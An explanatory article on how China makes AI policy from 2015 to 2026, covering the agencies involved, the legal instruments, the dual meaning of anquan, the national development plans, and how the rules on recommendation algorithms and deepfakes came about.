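# China's AI policymaking and Chinese attitudes to AI safety, 2015 to 2026

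## Who makes AI policy in China, and what the word anquan means

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through national plans, ministry regulations, technical standards and enforcement drives. The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction, and government agencies write and apply nearly all of the detailed rules. AI has been part of Chinese industrial policy since 2015, and the first major binding rules on algorithms date from the end of 2021. China still has no comprehensive AI law. Researchers disagree mostly about who really makes the decisions, since much of the process takes place in private, and about what officials fear. Officials may be worried about forbidden content and social unrest, about falling behind economically, or about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them.

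### Party and state

China has parallel government and Party chains of command. In the government, the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes laws, and the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, directs the ministries. In the Party, Xi Jinping leads the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. Below them are commissions, groups of senior leaders that each oversee a field of policy. The two chains are linked because a government body often also serves as a commission's office.

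Matt Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026, gives the two cases that matter most for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Since 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee. Writers on China call the combined structure of Party and government the party-state.

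Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, holds that real political power lies with the Party. The Party exerts this power over government through reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. The commissions and the State Council rarely handle the detail of AI rules. They give direction and approval, and the agencies below them write the drafts. The agencies also raise ideas with the leaders. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published an outline that called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the first Party policy document to do so. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC had helped bring such issues to the Central Committee's attention, and once the leaders approved them, the CAC wrote the rules.

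In 2023, Sheehan found little sign that Xi was making the decisions on AI, although many foreign observers assume that he makes every decision that matters. State media often credit Xi with directing regulations in other fields but had not done so for AI, and the texts lacked the uncompromising line that usually marks a personal intervention. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, also saw no direct intervention by Xi in the specifics. Both judgements rest largely on a lack of public evidence of his involvement, and neither covers the period after early 2025.

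### What each body does now

The CAC writes and enforces most of the binding rules. Its original job was controlling online content, and its early AI rules likewise aimed to prevent AI from producing or spreading politically or socially forbidden material, a concern officials call content security. It usually drafts alone or with borrowed experts, then brings in other ministries as co-signatories, which wins their support and adds their enforcement powers. Two subordinate bodies, TC260 (the national cybersecurity standards committee) and CNCERT (the national team that coordinates responses to cyber emergencies), do much of the technical work. According to Sheehan, these bodies have widened their focus over roughly the past two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

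The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The leadership apparently gave it this task after ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States. It also leads the implementation of AI Plus, the State Council's 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy. At a press briefing on 3 November 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

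MOST led AI policy in the years after 2017. Today it advises the leadership on science and technology, funds large national projects, and influences domestic AI regulation mostly indirectly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations, and provides technical support through subordinate institutes. The best known of these is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe MOST and MIIT as generally more lenient towards AI developers than the CAC, which favours tighter control.

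The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles law enforcement under the AI rules. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates this work, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports and extended these controls to AI models in October 2026.

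The State Council, which sits above the ministries, issues the major development plans and can adopt regulations that outrank ministry rules. The NPC and its Standing Committee, which legislates between the annual sessions, decide whether to pass a comprehensive AI law.

### The instruments, from most to least binding

China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* ranks the constitution highest among Chinese legal texts, followed by laws, then the State Council's administrative regulations, with the rules of individual departments at the lowest level. Standards and policy documents rank below these.

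A law needs a vote of the NPC or its Standing Committee. By default a bill goes through three reviews over six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. Article 40 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's text, requires the Standing Committee to publish a draft for at least 30 days of comment unless its Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which now includes provisions on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring, passed quickly. Lawmakers first reviewed the draft in September 2025 (Singh, 2025, *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*) and adopted it in October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

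The State Council issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. Almost none deal specifically with AI, since ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued nearly all the AI rules. The closest example is the Regulations on Network Data Security Management of September 2024, which cover data in general but include an article requiring providers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to manage the security of their training data.

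Most binding AI regulation is one step lower, in departmental rules. The best-known are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and other bodies issued in July 2023. Such rules often rest on the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that they give the authorities a basis for fines and other penalties.

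Standards are technical specifications. Under Article 2 of the text in AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. Article 25 bars anyone from selling a product or providing a service that fails a mandatory standard. An AI example is the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 alongside a CAC rule that requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

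The main recommended standard for AI is GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in November 2025. The T in its code marks it as recommended, so companies may formally ignore it, but the drafters wrote it to support the CAC's registration and testing of chatbots. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a critical essay from China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, notes that a developer must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before legally launching it in China. For developers that want to reach the public, the standard is therefore closer to mandatory than the Standardization Law suggests.

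Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and voluntary standards that carry no penalties of their own. In June 2019 an expert committee connected to MOST issued eight *Governance Principles for New Generation AI*, including respect for privacy. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which has gone through three versions since 2024, is also soft law.

Plans set goals for officials and impose no duties on companies. The standard example is the *New Generation AI Development Plan* of 2017, which aims for world leadership by 2030. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call such documents "wish lists". Plans work through incentives, with local governments responding to them with tax relief, subsidised loans and cheap land. Ministry plans can be more exact. In June 2026 MIIT issued guidelines with targets for 2028, including more than 30 "high-value application scenarios" for AI in communications networks,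 according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*.

In an enforcement campaign, an agency picks a problem and applies existing rules to it more vigorously than usual for a few weeks or months, without creating new ones. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI.

### One word for safety and security

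Almost all of these documents rely on the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English. Xi used it in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, calling for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Qiao-Franco and van Beek interpret it there as including national security as well as whether the technology works properly. Translators have to choose between the two English words. The Chinese drafters of GB/T 45654 gave its English title as "Basic security requirements". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" in their translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), because they thought the drafters were concerned mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

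That standard contains a clear example of each meaning. In its first appendix, *anquan* largely means content security. The appendix lists 31 *anquan* risks, and the first group is content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to harming the national image. To test for the 31 risks, a developer should keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh it every month. The bank should have at least 50 questions on each risk in the groups for political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. China Media Project examined sample questions written with the help of a body that played a key role in drafting the standard. One tests whether a model recognises talk of a democratisation process in Taiwan as "undermining national unity".

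The other meaning, which is technical rather than political, appears in the sections on training and monitoring. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue, and repair any they find. A model with a backdoor lacks *anquan* even if all its answers about Taiwan follow the official line. Developers must also monitor user input for injection attacks, in which someone inserts instructions that override the developer's own.

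The 31 risks don't include loss of control, but the list covers only training data and generated content, so the omission doesn't mean much. TC260 and CNCERT discussed loss of human control at length in the 2025 version of the Framework.

Security officials use the word even more broadly. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile use of AI could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security" (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). Here *anquan* means the safety of the political system, and the danger comes from foreign adversaries who use AI for propaganda and espionage. Analysts disagree about how much officials also mean catastrophic accidents when they use the word. When the context leaves the meaning unclear, some writers use both English words, as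 Sheehan does in calling a new TC260 group the "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

### What outsiders can and cannot observe

Researchers outside the party-state can read published regulations and see who signed them. The signatories and their order roughly indicate who has a stake in a regulation. For example, the leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, but the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023.

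Drafts are the next best source. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and MOST proposed 40 additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies, most of them concerning AI, and opened a month of public comment. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analysed the AI-related items the following week. When a final text follows, readers can compare it with the draft to see what changed, but they cannot tell from this who asked for the change or which ministry conceded. Drafts can also stay secret, since the Council of Chairpersons and the State Council may each decide not to publish them.

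Enforcement notices show how the rules are applied, though the authorities choose which cases to publicise. People's Daily reported that police in Taizhou, in Jiangsu province, had detained a man for using AI to invent a story about two officials punished for disciplinary violations. The case shows that police act against AI-made rumours, but not how often. Speeches and signed articles are also limited as evidence, because they give an official's public position and leave out the internal debate that preceded it.

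Interviews provide a little more information than published documents. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of existing institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it had received little public reporting. Sheehan learned from people involved that agencies had competed during 2024 to own the new body, which no published document would have shown, and that it ended up under the NDRC, although it is formally not part of the government. But outsiders often cannot check what they hear in interviews. Sheehan was also told that an NDRC vice-chair leads a government-wide working group on AI, but could not confirm it, and describes parts of the guide as informed speculation.

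Sheehan's 2023 paper offers a partial remedy, which it calls reverse engineering. The researcher takes a finished regulation, splits it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back through state media, academic papers and company proposals to where it first appeared. This works well for finding where an idea came from, but less well for explaining why officials chose it over its rivals, because they choose in meetings that leave no public record. The Party commissions' discussions, the advice that reaches Xi and the effect of the NDRC's coordination remain hidden.

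### Milestones, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: The State Council issues the industrial plan Made in China 2025.
- 20 July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 17 June 2019: An expert committee connected to MOST issues the Governance Principles for New Generation AI.
- 31 December 2021: The CAC and three other bodies issue the rules on recommendation algorithms.
- 25 November 2022: The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issue the rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content.
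- 13 July 2023: The CAC publishes the Interim Measures on generative AI.
- October 2023: Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches in Paris.
- August 2025: The State Council publishes the AI Plus plan.
- 1 January 2026: The revised Cybersecurity Law takes effect.
- May 2026: China and the United States agree to start a government dialogue on AI.
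- 16 October 2026: The Ministry of Commerce and MOST propose export controls on AI technologies.

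## Development plans and changes of lead agency since 2015

State Council plans set goals for AI and usually name the departments that will pursue them. The plans and the signatures on regulations together show which agencies the leadership trusted with AI at a given time and what it wanted from them. The NDRC led the first efforts, in 2015 and 2016. MOST took the lead with the national plan of 2017, and the CAC overtook it after 2020 by writing the binding rules. Since 2023 the NDRC has coordinated the other agencies, although the CAC still does most of the regulating.

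### Internet Plus, 2015 and 2016

In July 2015 the State Council published opinions on "Internet Plus", a programme for spreading internet technology through the rest of the economy. The English translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015), is available from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. The document lists AI last of eleven fields, after others such as manufacturing, farming, energy and transport. The AI entry is a short list of things to build: computing clusters and training data, smart appliances and cars, and better phones, wearable devices and robots.

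The State Council named the departments responsible for each field and noted that the first one listed takes the lead. For AI, it listed the NDRC first, followed by MOST, MIIT and the CAC. It put the CAC first for the item on network security.

The same four bodies, in the same order, issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, according to Calero, who compared five Chinese AI documents for CSET. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, lists nine groups of projects, from self-driving cars to wearables. The goals for 2018 were for Chinese AI to match the international level overall and for the market for its applications to be on the order of 100 billion yuan. The plan covers cybersecurity and the airworthiness of drones, but not ethics, AI law or job losses.

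### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017, the State Council released a plan specifically for AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan. It described AI as a strategic technology that the major powers were competing to control. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates.

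| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
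| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The translators later remarked in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* that even the plan's drafters might concede that the figures were educated guesses. In early December 2026 MIIT put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with over 6,600 companies, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That passes the 2030 target four years early, although officials have some freedom in deciding which companies count as core AI.

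The legal timetable slipped a little. By the end of 2025 the CAC and its partners had issued binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling, and the legislature had added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. But China still had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026 (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

The 2017 plan covers risk more than its reputation as an industrial strategy suggests. The State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, a system for tracing responsibility, and early warning of security problems. It wanted regulators to look first at employment and, over the longer term, at social ethics. The closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control is a single unexplained phrase about studying "robot alienation" with other countries. The plan is much more specific about using AI to control people. It says AI could detect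 changes in the thinking and psychology of groups early enough for the authorities to act, and so help keep society stable.

MOST gained the most power from the plan. A leading small group on science reform, a committee of senior officials, would coordinate the work, but the office that implemented the plan belonged to MOST. Sheehan thinks MOST probably also led the drafting. This gives some support to one of the three readings that DigiChina's translators offered in 2017, that the plan was partly a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters.

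The ministry used its position to fund research, set up expert committees and organise local experiments. The law firm HSF Kramer lists MOST's guidelines for pilot zones and its August 2019 guidelines for "open innovation platforms". Other ministries also acted independently. In December 2017, MIIT published its own three-year plan for the AI industry, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*.

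### The crackdown and the rise of the CAC

The government did not announce in any plan that the CAC would take over from MOST. The CAC's lead became visible in the rules it wrote, and that lead grew during a wider campaign against large technology companies from 2020 to 2022. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State entities acquired board seats in some technology firms. Outside technology, officials wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

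AI was at most a secondary target of the campaign. The leaders had other reasons for it, including Xi's "Common Prosperity" drive against inequality and political nervousness around the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021. But the campaign favoured a regulator with a record of control, and the CAC extended its work from online content to cybersecurity, data and algorithms. It also had a practical claim to regulate algorithms, which by then selected the news, entertainment and products that hundreds of millions of people saw each day on platforms such as Douyin and Taobao. The CAC wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and MOST fell to second place.

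### The reorganisation of 2023 and the return of the NDRC

When the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 and placed its office in MOST, the science minister, Yin Hejun, became the office's director. This moved the direction of science policy from a government ministry to a Party body. MOST gave up side tasks such as agricultural science and concentrated on strategy, foreign "chokepoint" technologies that China cannot yet replace, and reform of the research system. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry was now meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House office that advises the president on science. The changes brought MOST closer to the top leaders but left it less involved in AI regulation.

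In the same year, the CAC lost some of its powers over data to a new National Data Administration under the NDRC. The CAC had mainly restricted the use of data, whereas the new administration's task was to make data useful to the economy. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suspects was a political compromise.

The NDRC's coordinating role also dates from 2023, when the shock of ChatGPT made the leaders reconsider how much control to impose. Growth was poor, so an economic planner was a natural choice. The NDRC also gained a way to influence other ministries' rules, because new regulations had to go through what the Party calls consistency evaluations, which examine their likely effect on the economy and business confidence. The agency is well connected. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic relations with the United States, was one of its vice-chairs and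 then its chair between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Sheehan lists these ties but admits not knowing how much influence they give the agency.

Sheehan dates the NDRC's earlier role in AI policy to its projects to build computing capacity. That role probably goes back further, because the 2015 and 2016 documents both list the NDRC first among the departments. Its rise in 2023 therefore partly restored a position it had held before.

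The evidence for much of this is the order in which agencies sign documents. The clearest official statement of the convention is a note in the Internet Plus opinions that the first department leads. According to Carnegie, signature order and responsibility for coordinating implementation partly reflect an agency's influence, and they affect budgets and careers. Agencies therefore have reason to fight over their place in the list. The known signing orders for AI documents are as follows. The last two come from CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* and CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

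| Document | Order of agencies |
|---|---|
| AI entry in Internet Plus, 2015 | NDRC, MOST, MIIT, CAC |
| Three-year AI plan, 2016 | NDRC, MOST, MIIT, CAC |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | CAC, NDRC, then five others |
| Guide to AI industry standards, 2024 | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, Standardization Administration |
| AI ethics review measures, draft for comment | MIIT, CAC, NDRC, MOST, then others |

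The CAC rose from fourth signatory to first or second. MOST dropped from second to fourth on ethics review, although it had led the early push for mandatory checks. But the order of signatories depends on the subject as well as on rank. MIIT signs first on industrial standards because industry is its field, and the NDRC comes third on both MIIT documents. The NDRC's second place on the generative AI rules is good evidence that it had a stake in them, but it doesn't show what the NDRC changed.

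### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The NDRC's role became partly official in August 2025, when the State Council published its opinions on AI Plus. Premier Li Qiang's work report had mentioned the idea in 2024, but for more than a year it was mostly a slogan, and local governments set their own targets. Liaoning province, for example, promised an AI industry of 100 billion yuan by 2027. The opinions set national goals and, according to the text in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), assigned "overall coordination" to the NDRC. AI had been only the eleventh item under Internet Plus, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* pointed out, but it now had a similar programme of its own.

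The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The State Council did not explain how to calculate the rate, and it counts AI-equipped phones, computers and cars as smart devices, so ordinary consumer upgrades could bring the country much closer to these targets. Adoption in factories is lower. MIIT reported in December 2026 that a little over 30 percent of large industrial companies were using AI in production.

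The National People's Congress passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Five-year plans guide the whole economy and strongly influence budgets and officials' priorities. The newsletter aisafetychina counted 30 mentions of AI in the new plan (*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one deals mostly with applying it and takes many phrases almost word for word from the AI Plus opinions. In EUCLERA's translation, the planners also promise high-performance AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, better algorithms and open-source software. They mention "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", which is, according to the newsletter, the first reference to general AI in a major national policy document since a Politburo meeting in 2023. The Chinese term doesn't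 necessarily mean what "AGI" means in English, and the plan gives no date for achieving general AI.

The plan's table of main indicators includes no figure for AI itself. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. The planners marked this target as a forecast, not a binding commitment. At the same session, Zheng Shanjie cited a projection that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council set for related industries in 2017.

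On governance, the planners promised stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. They also wanted to manage risk over the full life cycle of AI, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Those three measures had already appeared in AI Plus, and aisafetychina traces them to remarks by Xi at a Politburo study session in April 2025. In 2023 Sheehan found little sign that Xi was directing AI policy. Xi's wording from the study session entered two national plans within a year, but this is weak evidence that he devised it, because officials may have prepared both the speech and the plans.

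Neither document mentions loss of control. The risks named in the AI Plus opinions are opaque models, false outputs and biased algorithms. The five-year plan's concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A general emergency system could cover an AI that escapes control, but the planners didn't give that as a reason for building one. They were more worried about jobs, and discussed unemployment and retraining in several chapters.

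Since then NDRC officials have become the government's main public voice on AI policy. On 17 July 2026 the agency issued an international plan, which LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) summarises as eight initiatives, including cooperation on AI safety. At the end of July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised faster work on the AI law. On 3 November the agency promised safety standards, which Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* describes, in the reporter's own words, as guidance against loss of control. According to the article, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng asked developers to disclose hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities, and called for international cooperation on safety.

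### The four-period account

To explain these changes, Carnegie's history divides the years since 2017 into four eras, which it calls Go-Go, Crackdown, Catch-Up and Crossroads. It argues that China's leaders treat technology as a source of growth and loosen control when they see the country as technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | Main agency | Economic figures | Policy |
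|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | MOST | Growth of about 6.5% a year; 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Tech crackdown, first binding rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, delay of the AI law |
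| Since early 2025 | Undecided | Venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in the first quarter of 2025 | AI Plus, mandatory labels |

In the first period officials saw China as catching up and wanted nothing to slow its companies down. China's share of global funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to more than the American share of 38 percent in 2017. State venture funds invested in inland regions that private investors avoided. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. Carnegie argues that many in the Party by then believed China had caught up with the United States in key areas, or even passed it, and that strict rules would do little damage.

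The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips that large AI models need. Property investment was falling, some local governments could not pay salaries, and people had protested in the streets against the pandemic lockdowns. The CAC's first draft rules on generative AI were very strict, but it softened them after scholars and companies objected. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, expressed the new mood in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

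The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak. Carnegie argues that confidence and the economy had risen and fallen together in each earlier period, and that leaders now faced conflicting pressures for the first time.

Carnegie's figures fit this pattern only loosely. In the first period, growth was healthy but officials thought China was behind in technology. The crackdown started in 2020, when growth was 2.3 percent, lower than the 3.1 percent of 2022 that supposedly forced leaders to ease it. Growth did recover sharply in 2021, and officials may have expected that. Even so, technological confidence has to explain most of the pattern, and it is harder to measure than growth. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader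 in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalled that five years earlier, in 2021, Chinese science policymakers still felt they were "doing the catching up". That was in the middle of the period Carnegie describes as confident. Both accounts could be right if science officials worried about the whole field while Party leaders looked mainly at surveillance and facial recognition, where China was ahead.

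### Rules and growth policy in 2025 and 2026

Conditions since 2025 are a useful test because confidence and the economy have continued to diverge. A Barron's article that Mint republished in August 2026 reported that Stanford University's AI Index team considered the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", and that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had come strikingly close to the best American systems. Meanwhile, investment in buildings, equipment and infrastructure fell by 8.1 percent in the first ten months of 2026 from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *China’s top planner seeks faster construction of state projects* (2026). In October it shrank by 17 percent, the sharpest drop outside the pandemic.

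Officials did tighten control after DeepSeek's success. They issued the labelling rules in March 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law that October. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the State Council included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its plans for the year. This reversed the earlier delay. The NDRC's briefing of 31 July seems to illustrate Carnegie's claim. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that Jiang used the briefing both to praise the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot and to promise faster progress on the AI law.

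The push for growth didn't weaken, however. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that officials at that briefing said AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent a year and the country's computing capacity for AI had reached 2.8 times its level of a year before. They expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks by 2030, but warned local governments not to rush in all at once. The new controls also came with concessions. Wang's November announcement included transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision with some protection from penalties.

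Later that month, the National Data Administration published a draft that combines the two aims. According to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net, the draft would make it easier to use data for training AI and could reduce or remove liability for companies that had taken reasonable precautions. It also forbids companies to generate content that endangers national security or runs against "mainstream values".

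Carnegie's claim therefore holds for one half of policy. Control tightened as confidence returned, but the push for development accelerated when the claim implied it would slacken. Carnegie had said it could not tell which pressure would win, so the persistence of both doesn't refute its account. It does make the idea of a cycle less convincing. Binding rules also accumulated through the supposedly loose years. The generative AI measures date from 2023, and in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The periods differed in how strict new rules were and how much say companies had in them.

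### Other explanations

Rivalry among ministries would also produce some of these shifts. MOST is used to funding research, the CAC to controlling information, and the NDRC to looking after investment and employment. If they compete to lead on AI, the tone of policy will change with the winner, whatever the leaders feel about China's strength. The 2026 data draft fits this explanation well, since it came from a body under the NDRC that had taken its powers from the CAC, and its main purpose is to make data easier to use. The changes of order on the ethics rules fit too. But rivalry explains the timing poorly. The leaders assigned coordination to the NDRC after ChatGPT, and an outside shock explains that choice better than a dispute that had been going on for years. Outsiders also see little of the competition between ministries.

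The technology also changed. In 2017 officials knew AI mostly as separate tools for recognising faces or speech, which left a content regulator little to regulate. By 2020 recommendation algorithms were choosing what a large part of the population read. Carnegie suggests a similar reason for the gentler treatment of chatbots after 2022. A chatbot's wrong answer about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. The labelling rules fit this explanation, because they apply to AI-made text, images and video that people can pass on. On this view officials respond to how far a product can spread forbidden content, and would have done much the same however confident they were. This explains what the rules cover better than Carnegie's theory does, but it can't explain why the leaders put off the comprehensive AI law after 2022 and took it up again in 2025 and 2026.

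Some observers reject the idea that control and growth are opposed. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan argues that China uses law as well as subsidies to promote new industries. In the plan's chapter on emerging industries, which the contributor cites, the planners propose sandboxes, "trigger-based regulation" and new laws for fields such as assisted driving. Chinese officials like this view. The Barron's article quotes Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, which the CAC supervises, as saying that security "safeguards innovation". Lu has an interest in saying so, and Sheehan has pointed out that testing requirements at first delayed some models and drove some companies out of generative AI. Still, the argument fits 2026 better than a simple cycle does, since the NDRC now presents legislation as part of its programme for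 the industry. It fits 2020 to 2022 much less well, because officials were then willing to damage whole industries to get the control they wanted.

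## How the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes came about

The CAC's first two AI regulations cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of an app sees, and deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound fabricated with AI. The algorithm rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and the deepfake rules on 10 January 2023. The CAC drafted both, but Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that many of the ideas came from newspaper editorials of 2016 and 2017, a viral video, a magazine article about delivery riders and a report by the technology company Tencent.

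### The policy funnel

As in the 2023 paper, Sheehan worked backwards from the finished rules. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" is unusual enough in Chinese that old state media articles containing it show when officials began to worry about the technology. Sheehan treated the number of such articles as a rough measure of the Party's interest. For steps that left no public text, Sheehan talked to advisers who had worked on the drafts.

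Sheehan calls the route from problem to regulation a policy funnel. It begins with a change in the world, such as a new product or a scandal. Economic and political conditions limit how regulators can respond. Xi's priorities and the Party's ideology then shape whether officials see the change as a problem, and what kind of problem. Next, academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies in what Sheehan calls the world of ideas. They have almost no room to argue about a subject like Taiwan, but they had a good deal on AI because the questions were new and technical and few ministries had old interests to defend. Finally, the bureaucracy drafts a regulation from some of the proposals, bargains over it and issues it.

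Problems don't always move through the policy funnel in order, and a draft regulation can set off a new public debate. Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI took place in the "world of ideas" and the bureaucracy.

### News feeds without an editor

The algorithm rules began with Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That year Xi demanded that official media serve the Party. In December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao's algorithm matched users with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. Zhang saw no need for an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than before, though it did not name Toutiao.

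Until then state media had mentioned recommendation algorithms about once every couple of months, usually in passing. The number of articles now rose, and many were critical. In September 2017 the People's Daily website published articles three days in a row attacking the algorithms for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and harming creators. The last article called for better regulation.

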